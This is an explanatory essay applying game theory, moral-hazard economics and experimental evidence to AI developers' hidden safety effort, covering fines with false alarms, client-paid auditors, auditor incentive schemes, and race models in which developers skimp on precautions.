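Hidden effort is safety work whose amount or quality outsiders cannot observe directly. Outsiders can read a developer's safety framework, count the people on its safety team and check whether it has hired an auditor. But they usually can't tell how hard its testers tried to make a model misbehave, or whether anyone read the alerts from its monitoring system. One developer may spend a weekend on a test and another may spend three months, yet both can describe the test in the same words.

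Incentives for visible safety work can reduce hidden safety work. Suppose a developer devotes 12 points of effort to safety, 4 to published documents and 8 to testing. A new law then fines any developer whose documents fall below a standard that takes 7 points to meet. If the developer meets the standard but keeps its total at 12, testing falls to 5 points, and outsiders see only that the documents have improved. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why an employer may pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well, because a bonus for the measured task would draw effort away from the others.

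Audits can have the same effect. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* warns of "overfitting to audits", in which a developer prepares for what the auditor will check and neglects the rest. But a developer that has to describe its testing in public may notice gaps and spend more on testing.

### Why sharing the rewards is not enough

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studied free-riding in groups whose members are paid according to their joint result. It found that if members divide the whole result among themselves, no way of dividing it gets them all to make the efficient effort.

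In the three-developer game, if all three contribute their 20 points, they produce 90 points (60 × 1.5). If one contributes nothing, it keeps its 20 points and the group produces 60. Nobody can tell who held back, so the group can't give that developer a smaller share of the 60.

Each developer will contribute only if its share of the 90 points exceeds its share of the 60 by at least 20 points. For all three to contribute, these differences must add up to at least 60 points, but the two totals differ by only 30, so no division can satisfy all three. If the developers could see who had held back, they could solve this by giving that developer nothing.

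An outside party can solve the problem by taking points from the whole group. Suppose a regulator fines each developer 14 points whenever the joint result falls below 90. A developer that holds back while the others contribute now ends with 26 points instead of 40, so it does better to contribute and end with 30. The regulator does not need to know which developer held back. The developers would struggle to run such a scheme themselves, because after a poor result they would all rather keep the points than destroy them.

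The scheme works only if the developers trust one another. A developer that expects a rival to hold back expects to be fined whatever it does, so it saves 10 points by holding back too. The fine turns the dilemma into a coordination game and punishes careful developers for others' failures. Attitudes to risk also matter, because Holmstrom's remedy does not generally produce the best effort when team members dislike risk (Rasmusen, 1987, *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*).

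None of the AI laws described earlier fines the whole industry for one developer's failure. The nearest equivalent is the informal penalty Barnett and King found among chemical companies, where an accident at one firm harmed the others. Online notes on Holmstrom's later work, *Holmstrom (1999)*, present monitoring as the other solution and credit the idea to the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz. A monitor who can see what each developer does can penalise the one at fault, but monitors make mistakes.

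### How false alarms weaken a fine

A false alarm is a finding of violation against a developer that in fact complied. The simple deterrence formula ignores this possibility. Suppose a regulator fines violators with probability *q* and compliant developers with probability *r*. Skimping gains a developer *B* but raises its expected fine from *rF* to *qF*, so it complies if

(*q* − *r*) × *F* ≥ *B*.

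A fine's deterrent effect depends on how much compliance lowers a developer's chance of being fined. If violating gains a developer 10 points and the fine is 14, compliance must lower that chance by at least 0.71 (10 ÷ 14). A regulator that catches 80 per cent of violators and wrongly fines 10 per cent of compliant developers falls just short, at 0.70. If the regulator catches only half of violators and still wrongly fines 10 per cent of compliant developers, the fine must be at least 25 points, compared with 20 if there were no false alarms.

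The table shows how the minimum fine needed for deterrence rises as false alarms become more common. The last column shows a compliant developer's average payoff when its rivals also comply.

| Violators fined | Compliant developers fined | Smallest fine that deters | Average final points of a compliant developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 20 | 30 |
| 50% | 10% | 25 | 27.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 40 | 20 |
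| 50% | 40% | 100 | −10 |

In the third row, compliant developers end with 20 points, the same as they would have if there were no law and nobody contributed. If false alarms were any more common, even developers that want everyone to invest in safety would have reason to oppose the law. The public might still want the law, because the precautions also benefit outsiders, which the table leaves out.

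False alarms also make existing fines less effective as a deterrent. If California caught half of all violators and wrongly fined one compliant developer in ten, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would deter violations that gain a company up to $400,000, compared with $500,000 if there were no false alarms.

A regulator can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but it will catch fewer violators. Suppose a stricter standard of proof lowers *q* from 0.5 to 0.4 and *r* from 0.1 to 0.02. The smallest fine that deters rises from 25 to about 26 points, but a compliant developer's expected fine falls from 2.5 points to about 0.5. Unlike a stricter standard, better information can lower the fine needed to deter. If inspectors could raise *q* to 0.9 while *r* stayed at 0.1, a fine of 12.5 points would be enough.

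Raising the fine may not make up for poor information as well as the formula implies. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, ran a laboratory game in which some participants could take from others and third parties decided whether to punish the takers. Potential violators responded strongly to the expected chance of punishment but not to its size. Sousa (2010) likewise found that a sanctioning system could not promote cooperation in a public goods game when enforcement was unlikely. Both results are evidence against relying on large but rarely imposed fines, although companies with lawyers and accountants may respond more to the size of a fine than laboratory participants do.

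### Breakdowns when nobody has cheated

Developers that interact repeatedly can punish one another by withdrawing cooperation, but hidden effort makes it hard to know when to do so. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem for cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Cartel members agree to sell less to keep the price high. Each sees the market price but not how much the others sell, so a low price may mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak.

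In Green and Porter's model, cartel members respond to any price below a certain level by competing hard for a fixed time, then return to the agreement. This threat is enough to stop them from cheating, so they know that a low price must be due to weak demand. They have to carry out the punishment anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they let low prices pass.

Suppose three AI developers likewise see only whether their industry has had an accident. The chance of an accident is 10 per cent per period if all three invest in safety and 50 per cent if one skimps. After an accident, all three stop investing for a time, and each earns 20 points per period instead of 30. If the developers care about later periods as much as the present one, this pause must last at least four periods to deter skimping.

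Under that arrangement, cooperation lasts ten periods on average before an accident ends it, and each developer averages about 27.1 points per period over the long run. A four-period breakdown therefore reduces each developer's total by about 29 points (4 × 7.1). Skimping makes a breakdown 40 percentage points more likely, so the expected loss is about 11 points, which exceeds the immediate gain of 10. If breakdowns lasted three periods, the expected loss would be about 9 points, too little to deter skimping.

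The developers in this example skimp on safety only during breakdowns, yet they spend four of every fourteen periods without investing in it. If skimping raised the chance of an accident only to 20 per cent, no breakdown would be long enough to deter skimping. Cooperation would probably soon collapse through bad luck anyway, so a developer would have too little to lose by ending it early.

When AI developers stop cooperating on safety, the public is exposed to more accidents, whereas the collapse of a cartel lowers prices for its customers. Developers therefore have a stronger reason than cartels to punish suspected free-riders without ending cooperation, such as by refusing to share safety research with them.

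### Punishing on unreliable information

Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, tested how unreliable information affects punishment. At the University of Bonn, 192 participants played a public goods game in groups of four for ten rounds, with 20 units each per round. Most of them could then give up 1 unit to deduct 3 from another player. Players saw each other's contributions accurately all the time, 90 per cent of the time or half the time, depending on the group. The rest of the time, the computer showed a random number.

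When groups could punish, average contributions were 16.8 units with accurate information, 16.4 when it was 90 per cent accurate and 11.3 when it was 50 per cent accurate. Groups that had 50 per cent accurate information and could not punish contributed 8.8, and the difference from 11.3 could be due to chance.

Players punished on 25 per cent of occasions when the information was half wrong, compared with 13 per cent when it was accurate, though each punishment was slightly milder. The researchers had expected players to punish less when they were less sure who deserved it. Many of the punishments based on half-wrong information hit people who had contributed a lot, and those people tended to contribute less afterwards.

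Players with the worst information earned less when they could punish (31.2 units per round) than when they could not (35.3), on a scale where 30 meant no cooperation and 42 meant full cooperation. In the last five rounds, groups with fully accurate information earned clearly more than groups that could not punish, but this advantage nearly disappeared when even 10 per cent of the information was wrong.

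Pressure from peers and the public may not keep developers careful. Critics who know little about a developer's testing may be as ready to condemn the developer as those who know a lot, and a careful developer that is criticized anyway has less reason to stay careful.

Ten rounds may be too few for the benefits of punishment to outweigh its costs. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) therefore had 339 students at the University of New South Wales play 50 rounds. The game matched the three-developer game, except that players had to contribute everything or nothing. In half of the conditions, a contribution had a 10 per cent chance of appearing to the others as a failure to contribute, while actual failures to contribute were always shown correctly.

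Ambrus and Greiner also varied how severe punishment could be. A player could give up 1 token to deduct 3 from another player under ordinary punishment, or 6 under strong punishment. Under strong punishment, the punished player could lose more than they had earned that round. The table shows averages per round.

| | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, 10% of contributions missed | Earnings, accurate records | Earnings, 10% of contributions missed |
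|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary punishment | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong punishment | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

When records were accurate, players contributed more and earned more under more severe punishment. When the records missed some contributions, ordinary punishment raised contributions but left players with the lowest earnings in the table. The evidence that they earned less than players with no punishment is mixed, since the difference is clear in one statistical test but not in a simpler one. They did earn less than players with strong punishment, who earned about as much as players with no punishment.

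For AI safety, contributions may matter more than the players' earnings, since the public benefits from precautions without paying for them. Strong punishment raised contributions from 4.0 to 16.0 tokens despite the errors. Deterrence theorists can cite this as support for heavy penalties even when effort is partly hidden, but only one contribution in ten went unseen in this experiment, and outsiders probably miss far more of what an AI developer does.

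Who decides on the punishment also matters. In an experiment by Ambrus and Greiner (2019), *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, groups that punished by vote cooperated and earned more than groups whose members punished one another individually, even with imperfect information. This was mainly because voting curbed the punishment of people who had contributed. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, found that the popularity of a central punishing authority depended on how well players could observe contributions and on whether cooperative players escaped punishment. Developers may likewise accept a regulator more readily if it rarely fines the innocent.

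### Auditors who depend on their clients

Auditors can make hidden effort visible if they report what they find. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required independent audits of its potentially worst-polluting factories since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Many audits cost less than the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

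In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the audit system for 233 of 473 factories in two heavily polluted areas. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Outside experts repeated the measurements after a random 20 per cent of visits, and in the second year the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The other factories kept the old system.

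Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent, less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, according to a summary of *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. This implies that false reports fell from about 29 per cent of readings to 6 per cent. The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. The reduction came from the worst polluters, which had been the most likely to face penalties.

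Because the researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, the experiment can't show which change mattered most. A government that moved only the payments to a central fund might not get the same result. Factories may still offer bribes to auditors they did not choose, and without repeat measurements nobody would detect it.

The same project tested more frequent government inspections. Inspectors visited some factories about four times a year instead of twice and cited them for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the effect was weak because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. Large fines do little without detection, but detection may also need consequences to be effective. Apollo Research similarly argues that AI regulators must have the authority to back auditors' recommendations.

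### Audits of AI developers

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from January 2028. If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor will have the same reason to please its client as the auditors in Gujarat had. The auditors that signatories of the White House accord promised to hire by the end of December 2026 will have that reason too.

An auditor that wants its client to rehire it may weaken the fine by lowering *q*. Suppose it discovers 80 per cent of violations but reports only half of them. The chance of a fine is then at most 40 per cent. If there are no false alarms, the fine needed to deter a gain of 10 points rises from 12.5 to 25.

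The conflict of interest could be worse in AI than in Gujarat, because auditors have fewer possible clients. An auditor with six possible clients loses a sixth of its market if one stops hiring it. However, some AI evaluators are non-profits whose influence depends on their reputation for independence, and Transluce refuses payment from OpenAI. This removes the financial tie, but OpenAI still decided whom to invite and what to show them.

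Illinois could copy much of the Gujarat system by charging developers a fee, using it to pay auditors, and assigning the auditors at random from an approved list. Checking the auditors would be harder, because an expert can remeasure a chimney's emissions in under an hour, whereas repeating a thorough test of an AI model could take weeks and require access to the developer's internal systems. With six developers each audited once a year, repeating 20 per cent of audits would mean about one repeat a year. The state could instead repeat a few tests from every audit.

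Even an honest auditor has little to check if the developer's framework is vague. A framework that specifies how many hours of expert testing a model must undergo gives the auditor something to verify, although a developer could meet the target with poor testers.

### Paying auditors to look harder

An independent auditor can also be careless. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government could pay private auditors of AI companies to invest in good tests. In the model, thorough auditing costs an auditor 1 unit more per company than careless auditing. A thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and a careless auditor never does. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart, but the companies can, and they decide how safe to be after seeing which kind they face.

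Paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch fails in the model. Companies that face a thorough auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody and earns nothing for its extra work. Auditors therefore stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors every time unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour. The table compares the two schemes when the payment is 1.2 units and companies behave safely only if their auditor is thorough.

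| | Thorough auditor's profit | Careless auditor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Payment only for catching a violation | −1 | 0 |
| Payment unless the auditor misses a violation | 0.2 | 0 |

The second scheme works in this case because the payment exceeds the 1 unit that thorough auditing costs. If careless auditors sometimes caught violations by luck, they would keep some of their payments, so the government would have to pay more to make thoroughness worthwhile. But a very large payment would encourage thorough audits of low-risk systems, which would slow their development for little benefit.

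The scheme does not keep every auditor thorough. In simulations where auditors and companies copy their more successful peers, some companies drift into behaving safely regardless of who audits them. Their auditors can then become less thorough without missing anything, and unsafe behaviour may return later. The published version, *Both eyes open* (2024), adds that the benefits are weaker when there are only about ten AI companies instead of the 50 assumed in the main model. This limitation is serious for the most capable systems, which even fewer companies build.

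The government also has to discover what the auditors missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it would need a strong monitoring capacity of its own. It could repeat some tests, as the experts in Gujarat did, or rely on employees who report problems. If it learned of missed violations only from major accidents, a careless auditor could collect fees for years before having to return any.

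## What happens when developers race each other

In the examples so far, a developer that skimps on safety gains only the money it saves. In a race, skimping can also help it finish first, so a fine equal to that saving may be too small to deter it.

Suppose the three developers also compete for a prize worth 60 points, such as the customers who will stay with whoever first releases a much better model. Chance decides the winner, but a developer that skimps on safety is twice as likely to win as a careful one because it works faster. Three careful developers each win a third of the time. If one skimps, its chance rises to one half, which adds 10 points to its expected winnings (60 ÷ 2 − 60 ÷ 3). The table adds each developer's expected winnings to its points from the original game.

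| What the other two do | It contributes 20 | It contributes 0, no fine | It contributes 0, fine of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute 20 | 50 | 70 | 56 |
| One contributes 20, the other 0 | 35 | 54 | 40 |
| Neither contributes | 22 | 40 | 26 |

Without the prize, skimping gains a developer 10 points, and a fine of 14 deters it. With the prize, skimping gains 18 to 20 points, so the same fine is too light to deter it. If the developers care only about points, all three skimp, pay the fine and end with 26 points each instead of 50. Each still wins the prize a third of the time, the same as if none had skimped.

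The prize for winning a real race could be far larger than the fines in American AI law. If a market is worth $10 billion and skipping a month of tests raises a developer's chance of capturing it by one percentage point, skipping them is worth $100 million. A regulator that catches half of all violators would need a fine of at least $200 million to deter this, which is 200 times the maximum under California's SB 53.

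A prize can also turn a coordination game back into a dilemma. In the earlier coordination game, a developer that skimped while both rivals invested lost customers and earned 25 points instead of 40. If it still wins the prize half the time, it now averages 55 points by skimping and 50 by investing. Even if an endorsement convinced it that both rivals would invest, it would no longer have reason to do the same. The fine of 14 would make investing the better choice again, as long as it expected both rivals to invest.

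A regulator could instead take the prize away from any winner that had skimped. With a prize of 60 points, a developer that skimped against two careful rivals and was certain to be caught would average 40 points, 10 fewer than by investing. To deter skimping, the regulator would have to catch at least two thirds of violators for a prize of 60, but only about 37 per cent for a prize of 600, because a violator would have more to lose. The European Commission's power to restrict a model's availability comes closest to this penalty. A restricted developer could lose its European customers, but it would keep the knowledge and researchers it had gained by being ahead.

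### Why knowing more about rivals can increase danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build an AI so powerful that only the first one matters. Each team gets a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

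The teams fear a disaster, but they also dislike losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when enmity is 1 and capability varies between 0 and 3. Luck in capability can therefore change a team's score by three times as much as dropping every precaution.

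| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

When every team's capability is public, the leader knows how close the second team is and cuts its safety just enough to stay ahead. Its safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.4 at full enmity means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If a team knows only its own capability, it takes risks when it is weak, so the danger is greatest when all the teams are weak. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, cannot tell that it is in a close race, so it has less reason to take risks.

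With three teams, halving enmity lowers the risk from 25 to 7 per cent when teams know only their own capability, and from 40 to 22 per cent when they know everyone's. Making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private when enmity is low and capability matters little. For three teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 75 per cent when capabilities are public and 81 per cent when they are private. The risk is lowest, at 67 per cent, when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them, and favouring technical approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

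The race model's result is about knowledge of rivals' capability, not their safety work, so it need not conflict with the experiments on hidden effort, where cooperation depended on people seeing one another's contributions. An auditor could confirm that a developer had completed its safety tests without revealing how good its next model was. Keeping capability private is harder when the tests measure dangerous abilities, because a rival that learns a model can break into computer systems also learns how capable it is.

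### A race in which teams copy the winners

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that teams copy whoever does well. In its basic model, two teams race through a fixed number of development steps. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but has a probability *p* of losing everything it has earned. The first to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it.

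Suppose the prize is worth 100 points per round to a team that wins at normal speed. If *s* is 1.5, an unsafe winner finishes in two thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 150 points per round. If *p* is 0.6, that winner keeps the prize 40 per cent of the time and averages 60 points per round. The table ignores the small amounts that teams earn and spend during the race.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
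|---|---|---|
| Safe team's average | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe team's average | 60 | 30 |

Two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones. But when half the teams are safe, unsafe teams average 45 points and safe teams 25, so safe teams start copying unsafe ones. Eventually nearly all teams are unsafe and earn about 30 points.

Two unsafe teams earn 50 × *s* × (1 − *p*) points each, which is less than the 50 earned by two safe teams if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. In the evenly mixed population, unsafe teams average 75 × *s* × (1 − *p*), which is more than the safe teams' 25 if *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). Unsafe play therefore spreads, even though the teams would do better if all were safe, when

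1 − 1/*s* < *p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If *s* is 1.5, this range runs from 0.33 to 0.78. Han and colleagues call it the dilemma zone. Above it, the risk is high enough that teams choose safety on their own. Below it, teams choose unsafe development, which also earns them the most.

Adding teams raises the upper limit, because one unsafe team can beat any number of safe ones. The table shows how the limits change with the speed advantage.

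| Speed of an unsafe team | Lower limit | Upper limit, two teams | Upper limit, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

A high-risk shortcut can spread even when it saves little time. If skipping a test makes a developer 5 per cent faster, the practice spreads among three teams even when it carries an 80 per cent chance of losing everything.

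When *s* is 1.5, endorsements could help in the part of the dilemma zone where *p* is between 0.67 and 0.78. There the two teams are in a coordination game, and each prefers safety if it is confident enough that the other will be safe. At a *p* of 0.7, an unsafe team averages 45 points against a safe rival, less than the 50 it would earn by being safe too, and a team must be at least 82 per cent sure of its rival to prefer safety. Below 0.67, being sure of the rival makes no difference, because being unsafe against a safe rival earns enough to justify the risk.

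In Han and colleagues' model, unsafe teams can also be caught and lose that round's earnings. When the race is short, this does not change the limits, even if a caught team earns nothing more until the race ends. In their main example, the market is worth 4 points per round and the prize averages 100, so losing market earnings is a light penalty compared with winning the prize.

Detection matters more in a long race, where the prize is so distant that teams depend mainly on what they earn each round. Safe teams then become common, as do teams that start safe and copy their rival's last move. So whether a modest penalty works depends partly on how soon developers think someone will win. A developer with billions in current revenue would lose more if a regulator interrupted its sales, but it may accept that loss if it expects to gain a decisive lead within two years.

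### Penalties and rewards that change a rival's speed

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe teams can slow down an unsafe rival, but doing so slows them down too. For example, they might report the rival to the authorities or the press, or refuse to work with it. This penalty can change who wins the race, whereas a fine takes money from the winner but lets it keep the prize.

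Punishment reduces unsafe play in the dilemma zone, especially when it hurts the target much more than the punisher, but it can work even when it slows both teams equally. In a race of 100 steps where *s* is 1.5, safe teams that don't punish do at least as well as unsafe ones only if *p* is above 0.78. If safe teams punish by slowing both sides by half the unsafe team's speed, this threshold falls to 0.67. It falls to 0.56 if they slow both by three quarters of that speed, and to 0.33 if they stop both completely, which removes the dilemma zone. An unsafe team that is slowed but not stopped may still win, but it takes so long that it earns little per round and few others copy it.

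Safe teams that don't punish can still free-ride on those that do. When every team is safe, teams willing to punish do no better than the rest, so they can become rarer by chance. Unsafe teams then spread again until the remaining punishers drive them back.

In the model, punishment does harm when the risk is low. If *s* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.2, two unsafe teams average 60 points each and two safe teams average 50. Punishment that is effective and burdens the punisher little can still make safety the norm, which leaves the teams with fewer points. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

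Rewards avoid this problem. A safe team can speed up another safe team by sharing knowledge or staff, though this again slows the giver. This helps against unsafe rivals only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, the limit falls from 0.78 to 0.44. But safe teams that accept rewards without giving any always do better than those that give, so rewarders stay rare. Where the risk is low, unsafe teams replace the safe ones, which earns the teams the most.

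In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe play at least as much as rewards do, except when a reward greatly reduces the giver's payoff but raises the recipient's by much more. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the better choice while nobody knows how large the risk is, and that penalties may be stronger once the risk is clearly high. The argument for waiting to use penalties is weak if the first clear evidence of a high risk could be a catastrophe.

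### Promises that make a team punishable

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues changed the rules so that only a team that breaks a safety commitment can be punished. Each of the two teams chooses before the race whether to commit, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A team that then breaks it can be punished by its rival or by an outside institution. A team that refuses to commit can act unsafely without being punished.

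In this model, committing is voluntary, but a team that is willing to commit plays unsafe against one that isn't. In the earlier example, where *p* is 0.6, a team that refuses therefore faces an unsafe rival and averages 30 points, while two teams that commit and keep their word average 50. A team that commits and then cheats averages 60 before any punishment, so the punishment must take away at least 10 points to deter cheating.

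The simulations give similar results. Openly unsafe teams dominate where the risk is low, and in the lower part of the dilemma zone, teams that commit and punish cheats take over. When punishment harms the punisher as much as the target, some cheats survive. When an institution punishes instead, a weaker penalty causes less over-regulation but also reduces unsafe play less in the dilemma zone.

Like the arrangement in the model, the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, but it has no penalty for broken promises. American law against deceptive business practices supplies that penalty, since it can punish a developer for breaking promises it chose to make. In the model, however, a team that refuses to promise loses its rivals' cooperation. A developer that avoids firm promises today loses little, because its rivals would probably not abandon their own precautions in response.

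### What the race models leave out

Han and colleagues built their model because data on the AI race were lacking, so its results follow from its assumptions rather than from observations of developers. Several of these assumptions make the limits hard to apply to actual companies.

The simulated teams are either completely safe or completely unsafe, except for those that copy a rival's behaviour. A real developer might guard its model weights well but rush its tests. The simulations also usually involve 100 players that can watch many races and copy the winners. AI has far fewer leading developers, and if the winner gains a permanent lead, the others may not get a second race in which to copy it.

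The calculations also assume that *p* is known, but developers disagree about the risk and have reasons to underestimate it. If the true figure is 0.9 and a developer believes it is 0.5, it will skimp on safety where the model predicts that everyone would be safe. In that case, better evidence about the risk would do more good than a small fine.

The speed advantage, *s*, is uncertain too. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so it may have lost more time through careless testing than it saved. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the possibility that unsafe behaviour could lengthen the race. If precautions prevent enough delays, *s* falls to 1 or below and the dilemma disappears.

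The most serious omission in these models is harm to the public. They measure social welfare by the teams' average earnings. In the low-risk example where *p* is 0.2, each unsafe team earns 10 points more than a safe one, but society loses overall if each failure harms outsiders by more than 50 points (0.2 × 50 = 10). Han and colleagues tested a version in which one team's disaster also hurts its safe rival, but they did not add harm to anyone outside the race. Harm to the rival left the limits unchanged in a short race, because a safe team that loses to an unsafe one earns almost nothing anyway. The claim that regulators should leave low-risk races alone is therefore unproven for any technology that can injure bystanders.

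### Competition and misconduct

Car emissions testing in New York State shows what firms do when breaking a rule wins them business. The state licenses private garages to run the tests. A driver whose car passes is likely to come back for repairs, while one whose car fails can go to another garage next time. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

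Each extra competitor, up to about the sixth, made garages more lenient, but by a smaller amount each time. New garages, which had few regular customers, were more likely than established ones to become lenient in response to competition. Competition had less effect on garages whose customers were unlikely to leave.

Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, so something else about crowded areas could explain part of the pattern. Bennett and colleagues think differences between the cars are very unlikely to be the reason. They found that competition raised leniency most for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which is hard to explain unless garages were manipulating them. This suggests competition does the most damage where safety effort is easiest to fake.

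The garages are closer to AI auditors than to AI developers, because they inspect other people's products and their customers want a pass. The state also fixed the price of a test, so a garage could not attract drivers by charging less. Developers have many legal ways to compete, and few of their customers ask for an unsafe model. But customers do want new abilities quickly, and a developer can release those sooner by cutting its testing time.

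Carmakers resemble AI developers more, because they design the product that has to meet the standard. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. The researchers measured competition by a carmaker's market share and the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead.

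Competition might also make people less scrupulous in general. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results, so for *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an experiment, and randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to the experiments. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and could earn a bonus by reporting more than someone else. In another, participants competed for a £10 prize and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

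Across all 45 designs, competition made behaviour slightly less moral. The average effect was about 0.09 standard deviations, which means that a random participant who had competed would behave worse than a random participant who had not about 52 per cent of the time. Results varied widely between designs. In one of the two analyses, eight designs showed at least suggestive evidence of harm and two of benefit. The half of the designs that other researchers had rated as better showed no clear average effect.

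These participants competed online against strangers for small sums, so the study cannot show how executives behave with billions at stake. Huber and colleagues also found no clear evidence that the harm was greater in the 26 designs where immoral behaviour could help a person win, though they had too few designs to rule out a difference.

The behavior of the garages and the online participants is easier to reconcile if competition mainly changes incentives. The online experiments suggest that competing by itself does little to weaken moral motives. The garages had more to gain from breaking the rule than the online participants did, because each driver they failed might take years of business elsewhere. If AI developers are similar, the people who run them would still respond to appeals to conscience, but those appeals would have to outweigh a much larger temptation.

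### A rival outside the rule

A safety law or agreement may not cover every developer in the race. Suppose a fine of 14 applies to only two of the three developers in the original game, without the prize. Those two contribute everything and the third contributes nothing. The two end with 20 points each, the same as with no law and no precautions, while the third ends with 40. The public still gets two developers' precautions, but the third developer receives all of the industry's gain.

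With the prize of 60, a fine heavy enough to make the two developers under the law contribute leaves them worse off. They average 35 points each and the outsider averages 70, whereas without a law all three would skimp and average 40. The fine can still keep the two careful because it deters each of them separately, but they have a reason to lobby for the law's repeal.

Light penalties and endorsements are more fragile, because they work by convincing each developer that the others will contribute. In the coordination game, a developer that skimps on safety loses its customers only if both rivals invest. If the outsider never invests, each of the other two gains 10 points by skimping, whether or not the other invests. Similarly, in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment with people, one or two free-riders were often enough to make a group of five fail.

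In the model of voluntary commitments, committed teams drop their own precautions when they face a team that refuses to commit. This punishes the refuser in a race between two teams, but in a race among six, five careful developers would have to become careless to punish the sixth, and the public would bear the risk. This retaliation may not be essential, since Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes in a version where committed teams keep their precautions whoever they face.

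An outsider's effect also depends on how close it is to the leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, only the runner-up affects the leader's safety level. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.9 ahead of an outsider in capability accepts a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.2 ahead accepts 80 per cent. Anthropic's policy of pausing only if it has a significant lead follows the same logic. A rule that covers the leading developers could therefore hold while outsiders are far behind but become harder to sustain as they catch up.

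Members can sometimes make an outsider follow the rule by controlling access to the prize. For example, a foreign developer that wants European customers must meet European requirements or be excluded from the market. Members have no such control over a military or scientific lead, which the outsider can achieve in its own country. In that case, they could try to slow the outsider down by refusing to share research, as in the model with punishment, or reduce the time it needs for safety by publishing faster ways to test models.
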